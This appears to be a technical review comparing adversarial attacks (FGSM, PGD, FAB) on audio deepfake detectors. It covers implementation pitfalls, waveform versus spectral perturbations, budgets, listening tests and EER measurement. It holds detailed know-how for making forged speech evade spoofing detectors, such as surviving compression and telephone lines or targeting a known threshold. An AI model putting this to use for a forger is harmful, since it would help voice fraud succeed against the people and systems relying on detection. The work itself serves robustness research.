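| Runs per input | 5 to 100 in the main comparison | 1 by default |
| Final search | 3 rounds | none |
| Limit on the perturbation | none | 8/255 by default |
| Further runs after a success | look for a smaller perturbation | skip that input |

The limit, called eps in the code, is separate from η. Torchattacks runs FAB without applying the limit, then measures the best perturbation found. If its norm is above eps, or if FAB finds no adversarial example, the code returns the original input unchanged. Averaging the perturbation size over all outputs therefore counts failures as zeros.

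The limit and the missing final search change what η does. On a linear detector, with clipping ignored, η = 10 produces a perturbation ten times the minimum. With the default limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, Torchattacks would keep that perturbation only if the minimum was below about 0.0031, or below about 0.001 for η = 30. Raising η on such a detector could only make the attack fail more often, even though the surviving perturbations would be larger relative to the minimum. An η value alone therefore does not specify an attack made with this code.

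The library code is also written for input values between 0 and 1, as in images, and uses that range for clipping and in the projection. Kawa and colleagues adapted their copy to waveforms, which also have negative values.

### FAB in AutoAttack

FAB is also one of four attacks in AutoAttack, the suite with which Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published classifiers. The idea behind AutoAttack is that attacks with different weaknesses are harder to resist together than any one of them alone. It counts a classifier as correct on an input only if all four attacks fail there. The settings are fixed, so that the people testing a defence cannot choose weak ones, even by accident. According to Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the standard version has consisted of these attacks since August 2020:

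- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, without restarts
- Auto-PGD on Croce and Hein's own loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB-T, a targeted version of FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the classifier

Ordinary FAB needs the gradient of every output at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation for a classifier with 1,000 classes. FAB-T picks one wrong class in advance and uses only the hyperplane between that class and the true class. The attack still succeeds if the input ends up in another wrong class. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found FAB-T stronger than FAB with five restarts on 29 of 32 networks, though usually by less than a percentage point. On MNIST, ordinary FAB was stronger on eight of nine networks.

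A speech detector has only one wrong class, so FAB and FAB-T use the same hyperplane. The bigger problem is that Auto-PGD on Croce and Hein's own loss does not work with only two outputs. Leaving it out removes the most dependable attack in the suite. Across 49 classifiers without random components, it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the strongest attack, while FAB-T was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70, and Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss up to 89.

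The Carlini–Wagner loss, z′ − z, is a natural replacement because it works with two outputs. In Auto-PGD attacks on 43 image classifiers, average robust accuracy was 49.5% with this loss and 48.5% with Croce and Hein's loss, although the Carlini–Wagner loss did much worse on a few of the classifiers.

AutoAttack leaves FAB out when a classifier has random components. FAB returns points on or very near the boundary, and a slight change in the classifier can put them back on the correct side. An attack on speech could fail in the same way if the detector's operator uses a slightly stricter threshold than the attacker assumed, or if compression alters the recording before it reaches the detector. Using a large η and skipping the final search would make this less likely, but the perturbation would be larger.

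## How are attacks built for images applied to speech?

FGSM, PGD and FAB all need a list of input values, the range those values may take and a gradient. For an image, the values are pixels. For speech, the attacker can change the samples of the waveform, as Kawa and colleagues do, or the values of the spectrum, as Liu and colleagues do. A detector in use receives sound, so an attacker who changes the spectrum has to turn it back into a waveform, and this conversion can remove part of the perturbation.

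### Changing the samples

RawNet3 takes the waveform as its input, so backpropagation gives the gradient for each sample directly. LCNN and SpecRNet work on LFCC features, and Kawa and colleagues make the LFCC calculation the first layer of each network, so that backpropagation can continue through it to the samples. If f = F(v) stands for the features of waveform v, the chain rule gives

∇ᵥ Loss = J(v)ᵀ ∇_f Loss

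where J(v) holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every sample. For a four-second recording, J(v) has about two billion entries (32,000 features times 64,000 samples), but the software never writes it out. It works backwards through the steps of the front end instead. Most of these steps are linear, including the Fourier transform, which splits each window into frequencies. Only the squaring that gives the energy and the logarithm have derivatives that depend on the recording, and both have simple formulas.

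To change the audio samples directly, PGD needs gradients through the front end, which computes the features. Audio libraries such as librosa don't track these gradients, so Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, had to rewrite several common front ends in TensorFlow. Their simplest attack is L-infinity PGD on the samples, with a random start.

An LFCC detector takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, which makes it sensitive to changes in quiet sounds. The same change to the samples moves the logarithm about ten times as far in a band with a hundredth of the energy. PGDL2 may therefore concentrate its changes on quiet passages, which FGSM cannot do.

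### Changing the spectrum

Liu and colleagues treat the log power spectrum as the input. It has 863 frequencies in each of 600 windows, so FGSM or PGD can change 517,800 values. The gradient only has to pass through the network.

Adding a constant to the logarithm of power multiplies the power. If the logarithm is natural, adding 0.1 raises the amplitude by about 5%, whether the sound is a loud vowel or near silence. A spectral perturbation therefore scales with the speech, whereas FGSM on the waveform adds noise of the same amplitude throughout. This also means that a spectral ε and a waveform ε are in different units.

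The Fourier transform gives each frequency in each window a magnitude and a phase, the position of the wave in its cycle at the start of the window. The power spectrum keeps only the magnitude, but the attacker needs both to get sound back. Liu and colleagues combine the changed magnitudes with the phase from the original recording, then invert the transform, which turns each window back into samples and merges the overlapping windows. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) describes reusing the original phase as common in software that separates mixed sounds.

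The alternative is to estimate the phase from the magnitudes, usually with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues tried both methods on music. When they inverted unaltered spectrograms with the original phase, the signal-to-noise ratio was above 90 decibels, so the result was practically identical to the recording. When they inverted mel spectrograms, which merge frequencies into 64 bands, with an estimated phase, the ratio was 8.71 decibels, and they stopped using them because the result was too noisy.

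### Why the sound has a different spectrum

Inverting an unaltered spectrum works because its overlapping windows agree with one another. An attack that changes each value separately can make them disagree.

Suppose a recording has three samples, (3, 1, 3), and is split into two windows of two samples each, which share the middle sample. The Fourier transform of two samples is their sum and their difference, and the phase of each is its sign. The first window, (3, 1), has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The second, (1, 3), has a sum of 4 and a difference of −2.

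Suppose that the attack raises the first sum from 4 to 6 and leaves everything else alone. Inverting the first window now gives (4, 2), while the second still gives (1, 3). The middle sample is 2 according to one window and 1 according to the other, so the inversion averages them and produces (4, 1.5, 3). A detector that analyses this sound gets the last column:

| Magnitude | Original | What the attack computed | What the detector gets |
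|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1, sum | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Window 1, difference | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Window 2, sum | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Window 2, difference | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The intended change has shrunk by a quarter, and the other three values have changed too. A better choice of phase can't fix this example because, whatever the signs, the first window requires the middle sample to have a magnitude of 2 or 4 and the second requires a magnitude of 1 or 3. No recording therefore has the spectrum that the attack computed.

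*DiffPhase* (2022) gives the general condition. A spectrum S, with its phases, is consistent if

S = STFT(iSTFT(S))

where STFT is the windowed Fourier transform and iSTFT its inverse. Only consistent spectra belong to a sound. The Griffin-Lim algorithm repeatedly inverts the spectrum, analyses the result and puts the wanted magnitudes back with the new phases. According to *End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for joint SDR and PESQ Optimization* (2019), this reduces the mismatch but need not remove it.

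Liu and colleagues compute spectra from windows that overlap heavily. Each window is 1,724 samples long and starts 0.0081 seconds after the previous one, so at 16,000 samples per second each sample falls within about 13 windows. The 600 windows cover roughly 79,000 samples, and the attack sets more than six times that many magnitudes.

How much of the perturbation survives inversion depends on its pattern. Raising every value by the same amount only increases the volume, which is a consistent change and survives completely. If each value's change had an independent sign, only about a thirteenth of the perturbation's energy would survive a least-squares inversion, and some of that would end up in the phase, which the detector ignores. A real attack probably does better, because convolutional networks respond to patterns across neighbouring values, so their gradients are unlikely to have independent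 signs.

### What this costs the attack

Kassis and Hengartner say that adversarial spectra are much less successful against detectors once they are turned into speech, for two reasons. First, many speech generators also synthesise a waveform from a spectrum, so this step can leave the same traces that a detector has learned to find. Second, the original phase no longer matches the changed magnitudes, which gives a signal no human could have produced.

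The mismatch is the more convincing reason for an attack like Liu and colleagues'. Koerich and colleagues' music genre classifier was right on 77.69% of recordings before inversion with the original phase and 78.49% after it, so inversion alone did not measurably reduce its accuracy. A spoofing detector may still respond to traces of inversion that don't matter for genre.

Kassis and Hengartner also argue that earlier attacks on detectors looked successful because the researchers fed the changed spectra straight into the network. But Liu and colleagues say they rebuilt the waveform and attacked the detector with that. PGD at their largest budget pushed error rates above 85%, so if they measured those rates on rebuilt sound, the attack still worked after rebuilding. They don't give error rates for the same attack before and after rebuilding, which would show how much rebuilding weakens it.

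Koerich and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They attacked a network that classifies spectrograms of music into ten genres, using FGSM and the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without a random start. They then rebuilt the sound with the original phase and tried it on a different network that takes the waveform. These are the percentages of recordings that each network classified correctly:

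| Attack | Spectrogram network | Waveform network, rebuilt sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.84 | 78.49 |
| FGSM | 17.35 | 28.00 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 11.58 | 33.85 |

Both attacks were weaker on the rebuilt sound but still did a lot of damage. The iterative attack was stronger than FGSM on the spectrogram network but weaker on the rebuilt sound. It may have fitted the spectrogram network too closely, but its perturbation was also quieter after rebuilding, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.19 decibels against 14.62 for FGSM. The rebuilt sound was tested on a different network, so the results don't show how much rebuilding alone weakened the attacks. The windows also overlapped by only half, far less than those of Liu and colleagues.

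Attacking the waveform directly avoids the problem, because the gradient for each sample already sums the contributions from every window that contains it. Koerich and colleagues suggest that spectral attacks may need less computation, since audio has so many samples. That is doubtful for a full spectrogram, since theirs has 110,767 values for a segment of 110,250 samples.

### Samples from −1 to 1

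The Torchattacks versions of FGSM, PGD and FAB require inputs between 0 and 1, the range used for images. If the code clips a waveform to that range, every negative sample becomes 0, which removes about half of the recording. Even a good detector might well misclassify the result, mainly because of the clipping rather than the gradient-based changes.

FAB has a further problem because its projection uses the limits to calculate how far each sample can move. Suppose a sample is at −0.3 and lowering it would help the attack. With the correct lower limit of −1, it can fall by 0.7. With a lower limit of 0, the calculated distance is −0.3, and the projection in Torchattacks can raise the sample to 0 instead.

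A programmer can replace the limits throughout the code, or leave the code alone and rescale the waveform:

u = (v + 1) / 2 before the attack, v = 2u − 1 afterwards

Rescaling affects the budget because a change of 0.001 in u is a change of 0.002 in v. L2 norms double in the same way. Two researchers who both report FGSM at ε = 0.001 could therefore have added noise of different amplitudes. FAB's overshoot η is a ratio, so rescaling doesn't affect it, but rescaling does affect the separate limit that Torchattacks places on FAB's perturbations. The default limit of 8/255 would allow changes of up to 16/255, or about 0.063, to the samples.

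### One output instead of two

Image classifiers have one output per class, and the attack code takes the largest as the decision. Many speech detectors have a single output, the score s. That output would always be the largest, so FAB could never detect a changed decision. Multi-class cross-entropy loss would also fail, because the only class would have a probability of eˢ/eˢ = 1 for every recording, and the loss and its gradient would always be 0.

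The pair (−s, s), which Kawa and colleagues' released code uses, solves both problems. With a threshold of 0 and high scores for bona fide speech, −s is the output for "spoofed" and s the output for "bona fide". The probability of "bona fide" is then

p = eˢ / (eˢ + e⁻ˢ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˢ)

Kawa and colleagues train their detectors with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a single output, which uses p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The pair therefore makes the detector look more confident than it was in training. At a score of 3, the probability rises from 95.3% to 99.8%. The losses for a bona fide recording and their gradients are:

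| | Loss | Gradient with respect to the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | log(1 + e⁻ˢ) | −∇ᵥs / (1 + eˢ) |
| Pair (−s, s) | log(1 + e⁻²ˢ) | −2∇ᵥs / (1 + e²ˢ) |

For a spoofed recording, −s replaces s. Both gradients are multiples of −∇ᵥs, so they point in the same direction. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and PGDL2 divides the gradient by its length, so using the pair doesn't change the steps of either attack.

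The exception is a detector so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to 0, which happens at lower confidence with the pair. At a score of 60, the factor in front of ∇ᵥs is about 10⁻²⁶ for the single output and 10⁻⁵² for the pair, and the latter is too small for a standard 32-bit number. The pair (0, s) would avoid this difference because its loss is exactly the binary cross-entropy.

In FAB, the pair doubles both the margin and its gradient, so the factor cancels, as with any rescaling of the outputs. In the L-infinity norm, the distance to the boundary is

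|2s| / (2|∂s/∂v₁| + … + 2|∂s/∂vₙ|) = |s| / (|∂s/∂v₁| + … + |∂s/∂vₙ|)

FAB therefore finds the same points as it would with (0, s).

The threshold matters more, because with (−s, s) FAB searches for the boundary at s = 0. If the operator uses a different threshold τ, an attacker who knows it can move the boundary to s = τ by using (τ − s, s − τ). Torchattacks also runs FAB only on recordings that the detector classifies correctly at this boundary and returns the others unchanged, whereas FGSM and PGD change every recording.

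### Recordings of a fixed length

Liu and colleagues' 600 windows cover nearly 5 seconds, and their attack does not touch anything after that.

Kawa and colleagues repeat short recordings to fill the detector's 4-second input, so a 1.5-second recording appears two and two-thirds times. An attack on the full 4 seconds can perturb each copy differently, but a forger who submits the short recording must choose one perturbation, which the detector then repeats. The forger can compute it by including the repetition in the gradient calculation, so that each sample's gradient is the sum over its copies. Submitting the full 4 seconds would let the forger perturb each copy differently, but a listener would hear the same words repeated.

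### Between the attacker and the detector

An attack computes its perturbation in high precision on the network's exact input, but 16-bit storage, resampling, silence removal or compression may then alter the recording. Neither Kawa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report error rates for their attacked recordings after any of these steps, so most of what follows is calculation and argument.

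**16-bit storage** rounds every sample to a multiple of 1/32,768, or about 0.00003. The smallest FGSM budget that Kawa and colleagues use, 0.0005, is 16 times as large. On a linear detector with 64,000 weights of similar size, this perturbation would move the score by 32 times the average weight. Rounding would typically move it by about 0.002 times the average weight, because rounding errors mostly cancel. Their smallest PGDL2 budget is 0.1, while rounding adds an error with an L2 norm of about 0.002. Rounding should therefore weaken either attack very little. FAB with a small overshoot is more vulnerable to rounding because it stops very close to the decision boundary.

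**Resampling** to a lower rate removes every frequency above half the new rate. A perturbation computed at 16,000 samples per second can use frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but a telephone line that carries 8,000 samples per second would remove everything above 4,000 hertz. This would remove half the perturbation's energy if that energy were spread evenly across frequencies. A detector that relied on the upper half would also lose information, so its accuracy on attacked speech could rise or fall.

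**Silence removal** deletes whatever the attack put into the silences and shifts all later speech earlier. The perturbation moves with the speech, but the network's windows may now start at different points in the speech. An attacker can remove the long silences before computing the perturbation, so a second removal should cut little.

**Compression** may do the most damage to a perturbation, because formats such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear, and attackers want to hide perturbations in that same detail. The notebook *adversarial audio examples* loads MP3 compression as a defence for a spoken digit classifier. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) leaves the effect of compression at different bit rates to future work.

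*WaveGuard* (2021) defends against attacks on speech recognition by converting recordings to mel spectrograms and back to remove perturbations. Spectral attacks can lose some of their own perturbation in the same way when the altered spectrogram is converted back to sound.

Attackers can prepare for such changes if they know about them. Kassis and Hengartner designed a version of their attack for calls, with added techniques to help the perturbation survive the telephone network's distortion. Resampling is linear, so an attacker can include it in the gradient calculation as easily as the front end. The rounding in storage and compression is harder to include, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

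## How are strength and success measured?

FGSM, PGD and FAB can only be compared fairly if they change the recordings by about the same amount. Their settings don't guarantee this, because FGSM's ε limits the change to each sample, PGDL2's ε limits the norm of the whole perturbation, and FAB's η only scales the step past the decision boundary.

Kawa and colleagues run each attack at three levels on waveforms of about 4 seconds. PGDL2 always takes ten steps, but they don't report a step size. The L2 norms below are calculated from the budgets for 64,000 samples, and the distortion values come from their paper.

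| Attack | Setting | L2 norm, at most | Mean mel-cepstral distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.0005 | 0.126 | 2.602 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.00075 | 0.190 | 3.460 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.001 | 0.253 | 4.182 |
| PGDL2 | ε = 0.1 | 0.100 | 2.445 |
| PGDL2 | ε = 0.15 | 0.150 | 3.637 |
| PGDL2 | ε = 0.2 | 0.200 | 4.500 |
| FAB | η = 10 | not fixed | 2.311 |
| FAB | η = 20 | not fixed | 3.508 |
| FAB | η = 30 | not fixed | 4.469 |

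### Converting the budgets

FGSM moves every sample by ε, except where the gradient is zero or the sample reaches the end of its range. Over n samples, its L2 norm is therefore at most

‖δ‖₂ = √(n · ε²) = ε√n

For 64,000 samples, √n is about 253. The PGDL2 perturbation has a norm about 21% smaller than FGSM's at every level, so it has 37.5% less energy and is about 2 decibels quieter. Rescaling the waveform to between 0 and 1 before the attack doesn't change this gap.

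PGDL2 is weaker than FGSM in the L2 norm, but it can distribute its changes unevenly across samples. An L2 budget of 0.1 changes each sample by about 0.0004 if it is spread evenly. If it is concentrated in a tenth of a second, or 1,600 samples, it allows a change of 0.0025 per sample. This is five times what FGSM may use at the same level, so PGDL2 can be the stronger attack in the L-infinity norm.

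The gap also depends on the length of the recording, because FGSM's norm grows with √n while PGDL2's budget is fixed. At 2.5 seconds, √n is 200 and the two attacks have equal norms at all three levels. On longer recordings, PGDL2 has the smaller norm.

Neither budget accounts for the loudness of the speech. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), which attacks speech-to-text systems, measures the perturbation in decibels relative to the original recording. By that measure, FGSM at ε = 0.0005 is 60 decibels below a recording that peaks at 0.5, but only 40 decibels below one that peaks at 0.05.

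Attacks on speech recognition have used larger budgets. *WaveGuard* cites L-infinity limits of 100 and 400 from earlier work and calls a distortion of 500 fairly perceptible. These numbers are presumably in 16-bit steps, so 100 would be about 0.003 on the scale from −1 to 1, three times the largest FGSM budget used by Kawa and colleagues. They still report slight background noise at their higher settings, possibly because FGSM changes nearly every sample by the full budget, including samples in pauses, where no speech masks the noise.

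### Mel-cepstral distortion

A norm treats all changes to the samples alike, whereas listeners notice some much more than others. Mel-cepstral distortion is an attempt to get closer to hearing. The software computes K coefficients for each short window of sound, much as an LFCC front end does, but its frequency bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. If c and c′ are the coefficients of the original and the altered recording in one window, the distance for that window is

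√((c₁ − c′₁)² + … + (c_K − c′_K)²)

The distortion is the average over all windows. Many researchers also multiply by a constant that converts it to decibels.

Mel-cepstral distance comes from Kubichek (1993), *Mel-cepstral distance measure for objective speech quality assessment*. He tested it on speech compressed to low bit rates, with simulated transmission conditions, and found that it agreed better with listeners' ratings than an older measure without the mel scale. That result may not apply to adversarial noise, which is a different kind of damage.

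As with LFCC features, the logarithm gives noise more weight where the speech is quiet. Noise with as much energy as the speech raises a frequency band's level by 3 decibels, while noise with a hundredth of the speech's energy raises it by 0.04. One implementation on GitHub includes a version that leaves out silent segments. According to its documentation, the measure is far from perfect for judging synthetic speech.

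Kawa and colleagues give no unit for their values. They cite a software package by Sternkopf and Taubert (2022), *Mel-Cepstral Distance*. The package's example gives a distance of 19.01, also without a unit, for two recordings in a folder named "similar_audios". That would be very large in decibels, so the package probably uses another scale. The values in the table are best compared with each other, not with decibel figures from other papers.

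Compared this way, the three attacks are fairly well matched. The highest value exceeds the lowest by 13% at the first level, 5% at the second and 8% at the third. PGDL2 causes less distortion than FGSM at the first level and more at the other two, even though its perturbation has less energy at all three. PGDL2 may put more of its perturbation into quiet passages, or the two averages may cover different recordings.

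The reported average distortion may differ from the average needed to fool the detector on every recording, because Kawa and colleagues average only over successfully attacked recordings. This makes sense for FAB, whose failures could otherwise count as zeros, but it can hide how hard the remaining recordings are to attack. Suppose FAB succeeds on 40 recordings with a distortion of 2 and fails on 60 that would have needed a distortion of 6. The reported average is 2, but fooling the detector on all 100 would take an average of 4.4.

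### The size of FAB's perturbations

Since η multiplies the distance to the boundary, the same η can produce perturbations of very different sizes. Suppose a fake is 0.00005 from the boundary of one linear detector and 0.0005 from that of another, both in the L-infinity norm. With η = 10 and no final search, FAB changes each sample by 0.0005 on the first detector and by 0.005 on the second, which is 20 decibels louder. FGSM at a given ε would add equally loud noise for both detectors. If two detectors have the same error rate under FAB, the attack may still have added much more noise for one than for the other.

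Kawa and colleagues report no norms for FAB, but their distortion values allow a rough estimate. In the L-infinity norm, FAB, like FGSM, changes most samples by about the same amount, so similar distortion suggests similar amplitude. Extending a line through FGSM's three values puts FAB's average change per sample at roughly 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.0011 for η = 10, 20 and 30. These are all close to 0.00004 times η, so on average η seems to have worked much like a perturbation budget.

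The paper gives one distortion value per setting, not separate values for LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3, so this estimate does not show that FAB's perturbations were equally large on all three detectors.

### Budgets on the spectrum

Liu and colleagues use budgets of 0.1, 1 and 5 for both FGSM and PGD. These limit the change to each value of the log power spectrum, but the paper does not state which logarithm it uses or whether the values are in decibels. The choice makes a large difference. This is the most that each budget could multiply the amplitude at one frequency in one window:

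| Budget | Decibels | Natural logarithm | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.65 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 12.2 | 316 |

A perturbation can also divide the amplitude by the same factor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of feature in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, with a budget of 5 and ten steps of 0.5, but they don't give a unit either.

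ε is most plausibly measured in decibels, because listeners could not distinguish recordings attacked at ε = 5 from the originals. They would very likely have noticed amplitudes multiplied or divided by 12 throughout a recording. This evidence is weak, however, because turning the spectrum back into sound can remove much of the perturbation.

Even in decibels, a budget of 5 is large compared with the waveform budgets. Before the waveform is rebuilt, the perturbation would be only 2 to 7 decibels weaker than the speech if every value moved by the full 5 decibels. FGSM on the waveform at ε = 0.001 is 34 decibels weaker than speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. These figures don't directly measure how audible the attacks are, because the spectral perturbation rises and falls with the speech, which helps to mask it.

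### What listeners could hear

Kawa and colleagues chose their settings by having ten volunteers rate the quality of recordings attacked with various parameters. For each of the three attacks, they picked a level at which the distortion was imperceptible, then added two stronger levels at which it was noticeable but a listener could still understand the words and identify the speaker. By their own account, people could therefore hear the attack at six of the nine settings. Their web page has examples of successful attacks at all nine.

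The paper does not give the rating scale, the scores or the number of recordings. It also does not say which detector's recordings the volunteers heard. This matters most for FAB, because a setting that was inaudible with one detector might be audible with another.

Liu and colleagues ran a more formal listening test, called XAB. A listener hears an original recording and its attacked version, labelled A and B, and a reference X that is a copy of one of them, then chooses which one sounds more like X. Someone who hears no difference will be right about half the time. Five listeners judged 50 pairs and were right in 48.4% of cases.

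If every listener judged every pair, the listeners gave 121 correct answers out of 250. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 55%. The result is therefore consistent with guessing on every pair, but also with hearing a difference in one pair out of eleven and guessing on the rest, which would give 54.5% correct. An average over five people could also hide one listener with better hearing or more practice.

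The test covers only PGD at ε = 5 on the larger LCNN. PGD should be harder to hear at smaller ε. FGSM at ε = 5 might be easier to hear, because it changes almost every value by the full ε, while PGD's steps can partly cancel out. In Koerich and colleagues' music experiment, FGSM left more noise in the rebuilt sound than the iterative attack did.

Small listening studies are common in speech research. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter found in *Are we using enough listeners?* that more than 60% of the papers on synthetic speech at a large 2014 conference used tests with fewer than 20 listeners. In data from another evaluation, naturalness ratings reached a stable level of significance only with more than 30 listeners. That number applies to rating tests like the one with ten volunteers and not directly to XAB tests, but five listeners are few for either.

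*On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) reports a larger and better test, in which 35 participants listened to 30 pairs of recordings and answered "identical" or "different" for each. Nine pairs were identical, so the researchers could measure how often people imagined a difference. Participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked, which gave them a good chance of noticing small changes.

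Computed measures cannot replace listening tests. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence for speech recognition, used a signal-to-noise ratio calculated over short segments but treated it as only a rough approximation of what people hear, so it added a listening test.

### The same attack with a success rate of 100% and an EER of 0%

Unlike the attack success rate, the EER has no fixed threshold. In a finite test the two error rates may never be exactly equal, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) takes the threshold at which they are closest:

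τ̂ = the value of τ that minimises |spoofed speech accepted − bona fide speech rejected|

The EER is the average of the two rates at the threshold τ̂. After an attack, the evaluator recalculates τ̂ from the new scores.

Suppose a detector gives ten bona fide recordings the scores 1, 2, …, 10 and ten spoofed ones the scores −1, −2, …, −10. With a threshold of 0 it makes no mistakes. The table shows several possible attacks, with the success rate calculated over the recordings that each one alters:

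| Attack | Bona fide scores | Spoofed scores | Success rate at τ = 0 | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | −10 to −1 | – | 0% |
| Spoofed speech moved just past 0 | 1 to 10 | all 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Spoofed speech raised by 11 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 100% | 50% |
| FAB on spoofed speech, η = 10 | 1 to 10 | 9 to 90 | 100% | 90% |
| Both classes moved just past 0 | all −0.1 | all 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

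In the second row, a forger gets every fake past the detector. Raising the threshold to 0.5 still separates the two classes perfectly, so the EER stays at 0%. FAB would produce this result if it attacked only spoofed speech and used a very small overshoot. Despite the low EER, the detector would offer little protection, because the operator would have to know about the attack to raise the threshold, and a forger who learned the new threshold could aim just past it.

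The fourth row assumes a linear detector, no clipping and no final search. FAB then turns a score of −1 into 9 and a score of −10 into 90, so most fakes score higher than most real recordings, and changing the threshold can't correct this. Increasing η can therefore raise the EER a great deal without changing the success rate.

In the last row, the attack moves scores only slightly past the boundary, as in the second row, but it also alters the bona fide speech. The two classes swap sides, and the EER goes from 0% to 100%. Kawa et al. and Liu et al. both attack the two classes together, so their EERs can get this high without fakes scoring far above the threshold.

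Liu and colleagues argue that an EER well above 50% means the detector's decisions are reversed, if the operator fixed the threshold beforehand at the EER point on the evaluation set. This is true when the attack moves each class's scores to the other side of that threshold, as in the last row. But if an attack left the bona fide scores at 1 to 10 and raised the spoofed ones to between 11 and 20, the EER would also be 100%, yet a detector with its threshold at 0 would accept all the speech, real and spoofed, so half of its decisions would be right.

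An attack can also do serious harm without changing the EER. If it lowered all 20 scores by 11, the two classes would stay in the same order and the EER would remain 0%, but a detector with its threshold at 0 would reject every real speaker. In *When Voices Deceive*, Schäfer and Ludwig (2025) used several measures to see which class an attack affects. The Malafide filter made two of their detectors reject much of the bona fide speech, though they still caught the fakes.

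Setting the threshold in advance avoids these problems. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in detectors, sets it at the EER point on development data and keeps it fixed for the evaluation. *AUDDT* (2025), a benchmark toolkit, reports accuracy at a single threshold. An attack study could set its threshold at the EER point on clean development data, keep it fixed, and report separate success rates for fakes and real speech.

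For FAB, even these rates would need a limit on the perturbation's size. Without one, a barely audible change and a loud one can both count as successes. Croce and Hein set such limits in their tests on images. Kawa and colleagues report error rates without them, so readers can't tell how much of FAB's success on a given detector came from larger perturbations.

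## Which attack does the most damage when the attacker has the model?

PGD did the most damage to five of the six detectors in the two studies that first compared these attacks on speech. FAB did the most damage to the sixth, RawNet3, raising its error rate to 85%. FGSM and PGD had much less effect on RawNet3 than on the other detectors.

### FGSM and PGD on spectra

For the first comparison, in 2019, Liu and colleagues based their models on the systems of two teams from that year's ASVspoof challenge. Few of the top teams had published full descriptions of their systems by then, but these two had. The larger of the two LCNNs copies the best single network in the logical access part of the challenge, and the smaller is a cut-down version of it. SENet12 is a reduced version of a network from the team that came 14th in that part.

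The three detectors were trained on the training set, tuned on the development set and attacked on the evaluation set. Before any attack, all three had equal error rates below 0.05% on the development set and between 3.9% and 6.2% on the evaluation set, so the evaluation recordings were already much harder for them.

PGD had five random restarts and, in the one example that the paper describes in full, ten steps per run. These are the EERs in per cent:

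| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger LCNN | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 93.1 |
| Smaller LCNN | 6.2 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 73.6 | 48.4 | 89.8 |
| SENet12 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 24.9 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 87.2 |

PGD did more damage than FGSM in all nine comparisons at the same L-infinity budget, so the difference comes from PGD's extra steps and restarts. On every detector, PGD at ε = 1 did more damage than FGSM at ε = 5. Many perturbations well within FGSM's largest budget could therefore fool the detectors, but FGSM did not find them.

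The larger LCNN was the most robust to PGD at the two smaller budgets. At ε = 0.1 its EER rose by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for the smaller LCNN and 7.8 for SENet12. But at ε = 5 it had the highest EER of the three. Its size may have helped against weak attacks, but one large network is not enough to show that.

### All three attacks on waveforms

Kawa and colleagues added FAB and attacked the waveform instead of the spectrum. They merged three collections, which together contain 41,217 real recordings and 702,269 fakes made with more than 100 methods. Because the fakes outnumber the real recordings by 17 to 1, the team repeated real recordings to balance the classes. They then drew random subsets of 100,000 recordings for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

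They trained each detector for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. They then attacked the whole test set at three levels per attack. These are all the EERs in per cent, with the highest for each detector in bold:

| Attack | Setting | LCNN | SpecRNet | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.27 | 2.58 | 1.80 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.0005 | 81.26 | 96.76 | 21.18 |
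| FGSM | ε = 0.00075 | 76.86 | 93.86 | 20.95 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.001 | 70.72 | 87.16 | 21.12 |
| PGDL2 | ε = 0.1 | 95.01 | 98.03 | 31.02 |
| PGDL2 | ε = 0.15 | 97.16 | 98.65 | 45.67 |
| PGDL2 | ε = 0.2 | **97.91** | **99.05** | 54.99 |
| FAB | η = 10 | 63.05 | 68.33 | 74.30 |
| FAB | η = 20 | 63.15 | 73.94 | 82.65 |
| FAB | η = 30 | 63.21 | 76.14 | **85.49** |

If about half of the test recordings are real, the random choice of recordings adds an error of roughly half a percentage point to the mid-range values, far less than most of the differences in the table. The effect of randomness in training is harder to judge because the paper reports only one trained copy of each detector. A second RawNet3, trained from a different random start, might respond differently to the same attacks.

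Kawa and colleagues conclude that no attack is best in every case. Croce and Hein expected this when they introduced FAB, because the best attack depends on the network, the data and the available computing time. But the pattern on RawNet3, FGSM's decline at higher budgets and FAB's nearly constant result on LCNN are odd enough to need an explanation.

### Ten steps against one

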